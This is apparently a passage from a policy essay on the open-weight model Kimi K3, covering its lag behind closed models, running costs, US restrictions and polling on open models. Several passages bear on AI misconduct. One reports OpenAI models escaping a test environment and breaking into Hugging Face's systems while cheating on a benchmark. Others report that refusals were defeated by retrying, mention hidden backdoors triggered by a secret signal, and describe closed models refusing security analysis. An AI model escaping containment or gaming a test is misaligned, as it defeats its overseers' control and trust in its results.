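One complete attack in ten attempts is still worrying. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone had given it a way in. But the simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

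### Why equal scores can hide a gap

Moonshot's first set of benchmarks included none on cybersecurity or biology, as scaling01 points out, and about two-thirds of them tested vision or agentic tasks. Developers naturally publish the tests that suit their models, but a government can learn little from a test of skills such as chart reading about whether a model could help criminals hack.

Even without cheating, developers can also train for the kinds of task in popular benchmarks, which makes a model look better on familiar tests than on new ones. When Epoch tested K3 on a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Easy tests also hide gaps, since two models that both score 95% may differ greatly on harder problems.

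The closed models' safety filters can also distort the comparison. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Moonshot AI disclosed that filters had sent 35% of Fable's tasks to a weaker model. The scores are a fair comparison for ordinary users, who can't avoid the filters, but a weaker measure of how far Moonshot has caught up with Fable 5 itself.

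Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so close partly because American companies were holding models back while the law on releases was uncertain. If so, restrictions can make the lag look shorter than it is.

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz took all this into account and guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. That seems a better estimate than six weeks. However, AISI notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

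### Who can run such a model

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open-weight model at the time. It uses only 104 billion of those weights to process each token, which saves computing time but not memory, because the computer must keep all the weights loaded.

Even in the compact format Moonshot chose, the weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Dugan (2026) calculates in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that the smallest practical set-up is a server with eight advanced AI chips. Renting one costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month. Dugan works for DigitalOcean, which rents out such servers. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to customers.

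Most people will therefore use K3 through a company that hosts it, where a heavy user would pay at most about $750 a month. Seven companies offered it on the first day. These companies can watch for misuse and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can.

This weakens the claim that "anyone" can obtain the model, but the most important part of the claim still holds, because a criminal gang that wanted to avoid monitoring could rent its own server for a day for about $900. People without that money, such as hobbyists, have to wait longer for a comparable model that runs on a home graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models this small match the frontier within a year.

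The second half of the step, that nobody can recall the model, is right. K3's safeguards also wouldn't be hard to remove, and they were already weak. CAISI and AISI found that they didn't stop the model from attempting attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but a few more attempts were usually enough to get it to comply.

However, Moonshot AI's licence for K3 gives governments some control over the hosts. Anyone can use K3 internally for free, but a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million a year. Very large commercial products must also display the name "Kimi K3".

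The newsletter Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company that resells models is above the $20 million threshold. The US government could block such agreements, for example by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list, but private downloads would be much harder to stop. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that courts might treat a download as exempt "information". Restrictions on hosts would therefore mostly affect law-abiding customers.

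### What a few months are worth

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious weaknesses in widely used software. Defenders start repairing them immediately, at a steady rate, and need T = 6 months to finish. If the developer restricts the model, attackers get nothing until an open model matches it after L months. Otherwise, they get the closed model on the first day.

The damage depends on how many weaknesses remain when attackers arrive and how long each one stays open on average. Their product, in weakness-months, is N(T − L)² ÷ 2T, where N is the total number of weaknesses and L is at most T.

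| Attackers' delay | Weaknesses left when they start | Weakness-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 months | 667 | 1,333 |
| 4 months | 333 | 333 |
| 8 months | 0 | 0 |

When L is greater than T, the delay prevents all the damage, even though the open model eventually arrives and nobody can recall it. When L is less than T, the delay still helps. For example, a four-month delay leaves a third of the weaknesses but only a ninth of the exposure, because defenders repair the remaining weaknesses soon afterwards.

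In practice, defenders may fix the easy weaknesses first, and some old machines never get an update. For those machines, a delay only postpones the attack. T must also include the time users take to install a fix, because attackers can study the fix to find the weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop.

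Open models can also shorten T by helping defenders who don't have vetted access to closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. A critic in the article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

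The delay helps much less if defenders need years to prepare. Suppose they needed five years to improve disease monitoring and stockpile vaccines against AI-assisted bioweapons. By the same formula, a six-month lag would remove only 19% of the exposure. Nobody knows the real lag in biology. Mowshowitz was worried by the lack of standard testing of open models for biological risks.

Developers keep releasing better models, so if they restrict each one, attackers stay L behind for as long as the lag lasts. The argument is therefore also mistaken in treating L as a one-time benefit. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind the newest one can handle tasks about a third as long (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8).

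Whether the delay L is worthwhile therefore depends on the restriction. The fourth step is probably wrong about withholding a few hacking skills for six months, which inconveniences some security researchers and may protect millions of people. It is probably right about withholding a whole model from everyone for six months to slow the same attackers, because that would burden users far more for the same delay.

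### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models often reply that each release adds little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what is already available. By this standard, K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, which was already out. K3 scored 32% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so the increase was real but modest.

This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because blocking a model does little good if criminals can download something equally dangerous. But it can mislead over several releases. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little danger, while the total danger keeps growing. Evaluators can avoid this if they also compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

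The futility argument is strongest where a closed model adds little marginal risk. If an open model can already do something, making a closed model refuse to do it protects almost nobody. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June may have been such a case, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Developers could avoid such cases by promising to lift a restriction once an open model reaches the same level, but they would need to test open models regularly to know when that had happened.

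### What could lengthen the lag

The Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models are short of computing power. Scientific American reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its K3 model because it couldn't keep up with demand. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says that Chinese developers get around American export controls by smuggling chips and using data centres in other countries.

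In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against the second method. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

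Suppose Moonshot were the only open developer, and each model it released matched the closed frontier of five months earlier. If it released a model every six months, the lag would grow from 5 months at each release to 11 just before the next, an average of 8. If it released one every year, the lag would grow from 5 months to 17, an average of 11. Doubling the wait would therefore add about three months to the average lag. The real effect would be smaller if other open developers released models in between, though the Chinese ones face the same rule.

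Moonshot may also have overstated its dependence on chips in foreign data centres, since a company has reason to tell officials that a rule will hurt it. Those chips are not its only supply. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3* reports that the company's disclosures point to Nvidia chips made for export and to processors from another, unnamed company.

The other main target is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

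Other observers think distillation happened but disagree about how much it matters. Mowshowitz says it clearly contributed to K3's success but was "clearly nothing close to the whole story". Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, thinks the gap is now too narrow for distillation alone to explain, and credits Chinese talent and investment. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation might explain this, but so might the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead.

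If distillation matters a lot, stopping it would lengthen the lag considerably. But it is hard to stop, because a company collecting training data can look much like an ordinary heavy user. Chan thinks the government could help by coordinating the American companies' efforts.

Distillation is also a problem for the first step of the futility argument, which treats the lag as fixed. Nobody can distil a model they can't use, so restricting a closed model may slow the open ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming, since Fable 5 refuses most hacking requests and its outputs would therefore teach another model little about hacking.

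That would encourage people who support such filters, but there is little evidence for it. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a subject Fable has no reason to refuse to discuss. Open models may therefore just be weaker at some kinds of difficult task.

The lag could also grow if developers stop publishing their models. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Alibaba has kept the most advanced version of its Qwen model for its own cloud service. Training costs are rising, and Moonshot plans to sell shares to public investors, who will expect it to make money. The futility argument depends on some developer always giving away a model close to the frontier, as has happened so far.

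### Do open models discourage investment?

Scientific American reports that Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, responded to K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The economic worry is that open models slow investment. A closed developer spends billions of dollars on training and recovers the money by charging for access. If a rival gives away a similar model a few months later, the developer must cut its prices, and investors may decide the next model isn't worth funding.

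This is plausible. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost, and some customers are already switching. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's sales grow so fast. On this view, L is the time a developer has to sell something that nobody can get for free, much like a short patent. A 30-day review could use up a quarter of a four-month lead, unless open developers also have to wait for the release before they can start copying.

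One reply is that companies can publish their weights and still make money. Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to K3, and other companies that host the model reach customers Moonshot couldn't serve itself. But K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign agreements, which partly supports Ball's side, because a company that could make enough money while giving its model away wouldn't need that requirement.

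A better reply is that investors are clearly still funding closed models. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, four months after K3 appeared, though it might have raised even more without open competitors. Ball's employer also sells closed models, so it would gain if open ones became less popular.

Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, and someone who agrees might see a fall in investment as a point in favour of open models.

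### Drop the restrictions, or extend them?

Even if all four steps were right, they would only show that it is a bad idea to restrict closed models while leaving open ones alone. A government could fix that by dropping the restrictions or by extending them to open models.

According to Mowshowitz, people who draw the first conclusion argue that the genie is out of the bottle, so developers may as well release a bigger genie. CNAS draws nearly the opposite conclusion and wants the government to test Chinese models, restrict them where necessary and slow their developers down. Amodei wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but that all powerful models should undergo testing, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

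The choice depends largely on whether a government could enforce the wider rule. The White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models, and Moonshot didn't submit K3 for it. Congress could make testing compulsory for American developers and stop American companies from hosting untested Chinese models, but it couldn't stop a gang in another country from downloading one. If the rule applied only to American developers, its main effect might be that the best open models were Chinese.

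Extending the restrictions effectively would therefore require China's cooperation. China might cooperate, because a model that can break into American companies can break into Chinese ones too. Until then, dropping the restrictions on closed models would give attackers the strongest models immediately instead of several months later. That makes sense only if the harm from the restrictions outweighs the benefit of the delay, which is the question disputed in the fourth step.

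Governments could also make better use of the existing lag by testing models earlier. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, only four days before the weights came out. Earlier tests would give hospitals and software companies more warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, even if nobody can prevent the release.

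## The case for open access and what the wider public thinks of it

Some people would support open models even if restrictions on closed ones worked perfectly. They may want a model that no company or government can take away from them, or they may want to study it, keep their data private or avoid depending on another country. Open weights help with all of these, though less than supporters often claim, because a few organizations can still control the training data, chips and computing power. In the few polls that asked American voters directly, all from 2023 and 2024, far more people opposed the open release of powerful models than supported it.

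### What open weights provide

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 because Anthropic could switch it off for everyone. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can't lose access this way. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace predicted that Chinese models, especially open ones, would become "an attractive back-up" for some purposes.

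A supplier can also refuse a particular job. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Hugging Face relied on open models to analyse the attack because closed commercial models refused on security grounds.

But downloading a model secures access only to that version. If the developer stops releasing new ones, the user is left with an ageing model. Users also still depend on whoever supplies the chips or rents out the servers.

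Open weights can also increase competition. A startup can build a product without training a model or paying a closed developer's prices, and several hosts can sell the same model, which keeps its price down. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) polled 1,006 American adults and found deep concern that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would dominate AI.

All four of those companies now publicly support open weights, which is a reason to doubt that openness alone threatens them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computing power that most users of large open models need. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that dominant companies can entrench their position by opening parts of a system while profiting from outside contributors' work.

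The case for outside inspection is stronger, because researchers can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, alter it and examine its internal workings. Supporters often compare this with open-source software, whose users can read the code and find mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can work out what a model does by reading its trillions of weights, as a programmer can with code.

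Researchers also need the training data to find out what a model learned from, or to reproduce it. DeepSeek published R1's weights and training methods but not its data. Critics call it "open-washing" when developers claim openness but leave out such important parts. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI releases fully open models, though Smith and colleagues note that such projects get less attention and use than large companies' models.

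Privacy is a more practical reason for open access. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models.

This works best with small models. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 will go through a host, which may be able to see their data just as a closed developer can, but they may be able to choose a host in a country they trust. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 AI users in which 71% of Americans and 87% of people in the EU were willing to use Chinese models. More than half would use only models hosted outside China.

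Governments have similar worries about their countries' access to models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) cites experts who thought Washington was hurting U.S. AI exports by making ad hoc decisions about who could use advanced models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, also expected other countries' desire for AI sovereignty to hinder those exports. A country that has a model's weights can keep using it whatever Washington decides, but it still needs chips and someone to publish the next model.

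Models that help one country become more independent can also give another country influence over it. Senator Tom Cotton wants foreign customers to build on American models so that the United States can set "standards, norms, and dependencies", according to a letter from his office. China has similar ambitions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that President Xi Jinping called for global cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The day before, 29 countries had agreed to set up a new AI organisation there.

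A model can also reflect its developer's politics. Users found that DeepSeek's R1 model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove this kind of censorship, which it could do only because it had the model's weights.

### Is openness an end in itself?

Smith and colleagues held a workshop on responsible openness, and more than half of the 75 people who registered were academics. The participants' proposals conflicted over whether openness is an end or a means. Someone who wants open models only because they are cheap should be just as happy with a cheap closed one, but someone who thinks people have a right to own and alter the tools they depend on will see any restriction as a loss, even if it is justified because it prevents a disaster.

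Most of the practical benefits of open models don't require the most capable ones. A clinic can protect its records with a year-old model, and a startup can sort customer emails with one that costs almost nothing to run. A rule that kept only the most dangerous models closed would therefore preserve much of what people value about openness. It would be worse for those who want competition at the frontier and for countries that want AI as good as America's.

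### Mozilla, the 2024 consultation and SB 1047

Supporters of open models organised in late 2023 as governments began to discuss restrictions. On 31 October, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the journalist Maria Ressa. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said that closed ones could be abused too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They rejected the idea that only tight corporate control could prevent society-wide harm.

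The day before, President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study the question. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. In July it concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The comments came from people and organisations interested enough to write in, so we can't infer from them what most Americans thought.

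Developers opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Early versions required developers to be able to shut down their models, which is impossible once copies are on other people's computers. Developers also feared that they would be liable for what others did with modified copies of their models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research.

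State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, addressed the first objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. He partly addressed the second by making anyone who spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. But removing safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to guard against it. That was a serious burden on open developers, but the removal of safeguards was one of the main dangers the bill was meant to reduce.

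### Reports of a ban on Chinese models

Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, reported on 15 July that people in Washington had been talking for weeks about a White House move against these models. Kimi K3 appeared a day or so later. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) revealed that officials had considered several restrictions in 2025:

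- The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered issuing a warning about the laboratories.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
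- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its power to protect supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 renewed interest in the idea. One of Axios' sources expected the government to rely on purchasing rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure rather than an outright ban.

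A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. This denial is consistent with most of what Axios reported, because milder measures could also drive American companies away from Chinese models.

Through the newly formed Little Tech Association, nearly 200 American startups asked President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios, to use targeted safeguards instead of a ban. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die" and force the rest to spend money on Anthropic.

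The number of companies at risk is uncertain. Cotton's letter cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models, but the investor Martin Casado gave a similar figure in 2025 only for startups that used open models. Some startups could also have switched to American open models, though these were weaker. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an older model than K3. A ban would probably have raised many startups' costs but put fewer of them out of business than Doshi predicted.

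### The open-weights letter

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and tests. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that dependence on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

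The open-weights letter started with 25 signatories, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the weekend. The letter had 77 signatories when PPC Land published *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) and about 270 by August, but Anthropic had not signed.

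The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still want to keep Chinese models out of the United States. This may explain why reports on OpenAI seem to conflict. OpenAI signed the letter, yet The Next Web names it and Anthropic among the companies pushing hardest for curbs on Chinese models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as clearly opposed to a ban, though he avoided saying so directly.

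### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and noted that it could keep its best model secret. He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thought a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing to stop them, because legitimate American businesses were unlikely to carry them out.

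Amodei is right about the attackers, but some officials also worried that a developer could hide a backdoor in a model, which would work normally until it received a secret signal. The victims would be law-abiding businesses, which a ban could protect. Huang has called claims about Chinese backdoors a misconception. Independent tests would settle this better than his word, though they might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

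Amodei also disagreed with the signatories about defence. He thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, particularly in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but developing and distributing a defence would take years.

He wanted stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban. American companies could keep using the Chinese models they already had, but these measures could still hurt open developers. The first two would slow Chinese companies. The safety tests would be harder for an open model to pass, because a closed developer can rely on filters and monitoring that users of an open model can leave out. That would benefit Anthropic, but it would also reflect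 a real difference in risk.

One of Axios' anonymous sources said leading AI laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. Axios doesn't name the laboratories, so its report doesn't disprove Amodei's denial.

The government's voluntary framework didn't settle the dispute. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that limits on Chinese models were still under separate negotiation. The Commerce Department's November rule on data centres restricts the chips used to build Chinese models rather than the models themselves, so it is closer to Amodei's first request than to a ban.

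### The money on each side

Nvidia gains when more companies run their own models, because those companies need chips. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, want to depend on it less, so users of open models could become more important to Nvidia. Startups such as Replit, which build on other companies' models, want lower prices. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

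Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models that nobody else can offer without their permission, so free alternatives threaten both companies. OpenAI seems to have acted against its own interests by signing the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which worked closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6, may fear a precedent for the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, because the letter didn't commit any signatory to publishing a model.

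In a September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 68% of voters thought companies that advocated strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. The poll was taken before most of the disputes over Anthropic, and opinions of AI companies have worsened since.

### What voters said about open models

The same poll, of 1,118 voters, included the first of two direct questions about open models, which AIPI reported in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. AIPI asked the second in a May 2024 poll of 1,053 people. It also asked whether Congress should ban the export of powerful models to China and other potential adversaries, and asked again in January 2025.

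| Poll | Question | For restriction | Against restriction | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, September 2023 | Open-sourcing powerful models | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| AIPI, May 2024 | Open-sourcing powerful models | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| AIPI, May 2024 | Outlawing exports to adversaries | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| AIPI (2025), January 2025 | Outlawing exports to adversaries | 63% | 15% | 23% |

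In a 2024 poll, Republicans opposed open-sourcing powerful models by 74% to 5%, and Democrats opposed it by 48% to 25%. The exact party figures are unreliable, because the poll's 4.9-point margin of error suggests a random sample of only about 400 people. Still, Republican voters seem to have disagreed with some of their leaders. JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, supported open models as a remedy for political bias in AI. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that only 31% of Trump voters agreed with him.

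In that AIPI poll, respondents also chose more secure models that would keep advanced AI from China over less secure ones that might protect free speech, by 43 points. This is weak evidence against open models, because the question assumed they were less secure and named free speech as their only benefit.

### Newer polls ask about something else

No published poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured Americans' views on whether developers should be free to publish powerful models, or whether the government should ban Chinese ones. The direct evidence is therefore more than two years old and predates DeepSeek's R1, the Fable 5 shutdown and Kimi K3.

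The closest recent poll questions are about chips and foreign adversaries. A second June 2026 poll by AIPI (2026) confirmed that a majority of likely voters rank keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries above faster innovation. In a May survey for American Compass, a conservative think tank, 58% of Americans wanted a complete ban on exports of advanced AI chips to China. But people who want to keep American chips out of China may still want to use a free Chinese model.

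RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

However, the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 57% of the 2,076 registered voters surveyed that February had never heard of DeepSeek. Only 7% called themselves familiar with it. In the poll's national-security section, 73% agreed with restricting chip sales to China, so many people evidently had an opinion about competition with China without knowing its best-known AI company.

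### Did voters know what they were opposing?

Survey respondents probably didn't understand very well what open models are. AIPI wrote that it simplified its 2023 question because most respondents wouldn't know what a model's weights were. In 2024 it described open-source models as ones whose "code is public", which people could easily take to mean that experts could read the code. They might not have realised that anyone could download a working copy, remove its safeguards and keep it for ever.

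Fuller information could change opinions in either direction. Some people might become more opposed if they learned that nobody can recall a published model. Others might become more favourable if they learned that a hospital could use one without sharing patients' records, or that a company couldn't suddenly withdraw it. AIPI gave an argument for each side in 2024, but the case for openness was abstract, about distributing power, while the case against it mentioned biological weapons. This may partly explain why opposition was higher than in 2023.

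The 2024 question was also ambiguous because it was about whether "we" should open source powerful models. Someone who answered no might have meant that companies should choose not to publish them, or that the law should forbid it, which would let the government punish a developer for publishing one.

The question about exports is even harder to interpret. Anyone in China can download published weights, so a strict ban on exporting powerful models would also stop developers from publishing their weights. AIPI told respondents that critics thought export controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models", but many of them probably didn't realize how much the ban would cover.

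Neither direct question included the option of publishing a powerful model only after it passes a safety test. Opposition to open models might fall if people could choose testing instead, just as support for a ban on more powerful AI fell in 2026 when AIPI offered guardrails as an alternative.

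## Who objects, and what they do about it

Commenters on technology forums often treat AI safety rules as a trick by large companies, while most Americans polled want more regulation. Few people outside the industry have organised against safety rules. The best-known petitions and protests have demanded stricter limits on AI, and the local votes of November 2026 were mostly about the costs of data centres.

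### An argument on Hacker News

In June 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and start-up founders, argued about Dario Amodei's essay calling for mandatory tests of frontier models. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) reports that the thread had 118 points and that its top comment accused Anthropic of wanting the state to protect it from competitors. The commenter called this an old story, "although their CEOs rarely publish blog posts about it".

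Regulatory capture was the most common objection. Commenters said that start-ups couldn't pay for audits, that Anthropic would help design tests its own models could pass, and that the essay was publicity before the company sold shares to the public. Fewer people worried about officials or unequal access, though one commenter imagined needing a temporary government licence to have Claude check their own code for flaws.

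Open models came up often. Several commenters feared that the rules would put an end to them, because they read Amodei's demand that companies protect their model weights as a ban on publishing those weights. Hardly anyone argued that open models would make the rules futile.

One user asked how testing could shut out competitors, since any company able to train a model above the threshold must already be rich. Others replied that training may get cheaper, that a rival might want to publish its weights, and that Amodei could influence the tests. The reply about cheaper training is weak, because Anthropic's plan also exempts small companies. The reply about publishing weights is stronger, because most developers of open models couldn't easily pay for the tests, as The Context notes.

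A minority defended the essay. One user could not understand why others would dismiss a serious danger just because the man describing it had something to sell. A critic replied that people should treat everything a chief executive says before a share sale as marketing. The Context suggests asking instead which risk each proposal reduces, who pays for it and who decides when it applies.

Some safety campaigners had the opposite complaint. Amadori argued in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the essay "does not address catastrophic risks" because the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI as well as its release. Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

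### Why the loudest view may not be the most common

The thread's 118 points don't measure support for either side. Hacker News users can vote for a submission but not against it, and many vote for a link because they want to discuss it. Readers can see the order of the comments but not their scores. Users can also hide a comment by flagging it, and in this thread a moderator removed the flags from one that didn't seem to deserve them.

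People who disagree with a forum's usual opinion may also stay silent. One of the essay's defenders had posted only once before in five years. After another user found this suspicious, the defender explained that they were shy and felt they disagreed with most of the site.

Small differences in people's willingness to comment can have a large effect on which views appear in a thread. Suppose 1,000 people read a thread and 200 of them think the rules are a trick. If 10% of those 200 comment but only 1% of the other 800 do, the thread will have 20 hostile comments and 8 others, so 71% of the comments will come from a fifth of the readers.

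Even if we knew what every Hacker News user thinks, we would learn little about the public, because so many of those users work in technology. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* describes a study of nearly 34,000 Reddit comments, in which the tech community was more strongly divided over AI than other users.

### What people discuss on Reddit

Reddit has a wider range of users than Hacker News, and safety rules are only a small part of what they say about AI. *What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI* sorted 6,374 posts from early 2026 into 23 topics, the largest of which held only about a tenth of the posts. The most negative posts were about job losses, AI-generated spam, cheating and other misuse in schools, harm to creative work, and loss of trust in particular AI companies. Posts about regulation were closer to neutral.

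This fits the polls, in which people worry most about privacy, children and jobs. But the author searched for posts using 40 terms, including "AI safety" and "AI replace jobs", so the choice of terms partly determined which topics appeared. A neutral tone also doesn't mean support, because someone can calmly oppose a law, and many posts about regulation probably just pass on news.

Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes a larger study of hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts since 2022, which found a lasting split over whether to trust the technology. Trust here means believing that AI gives reliable answers, and someone who finds a chatbot useful may still want the government to test the next one. X ended free access to its data in 2023, so it is harder to study than Reddit was in those years.

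### Ten thousand letters to the White House

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to sort them. It discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group included private individuals, but also universities, trade associations and banks.

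The large companies mostly wanted light regulation and a federal law to override state ones. Anthropic was an exception on safety, asking for mandatory tests if there was evidence of critical national-security risks. Civil society groups focused more on accountability, civil liberties and copyright.

The language model had to give each response one or two of six labels, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate", but no label meant simply being against AI. The model found no valid second label for 463 civil society responses, which were broadly hostile. Many called AI's use of copyrighted work theft, and some wanted to halt development. The researchers also discarded blunt opposition that offered no policy advice, including a comment that called AI "a huckster scam". Their method was reasonable for studying proposals, but it undercounts people who just dislike AI.

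The responses came from people who chose to take part, so Carvão and colleagues are wrong to call them "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

Governments often do little to reach a wider public. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that the governments of Australia, Colombia and the United States relied heavily on their own websites to collect comments in AI consultations. Canada drew more than 11,300 participants to a consultation on its AI strategy. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided, but it only counted keywords, so an entry calling ethical worries exaggerated would have counted as mentioning harm.

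### Do officials listen to comments?

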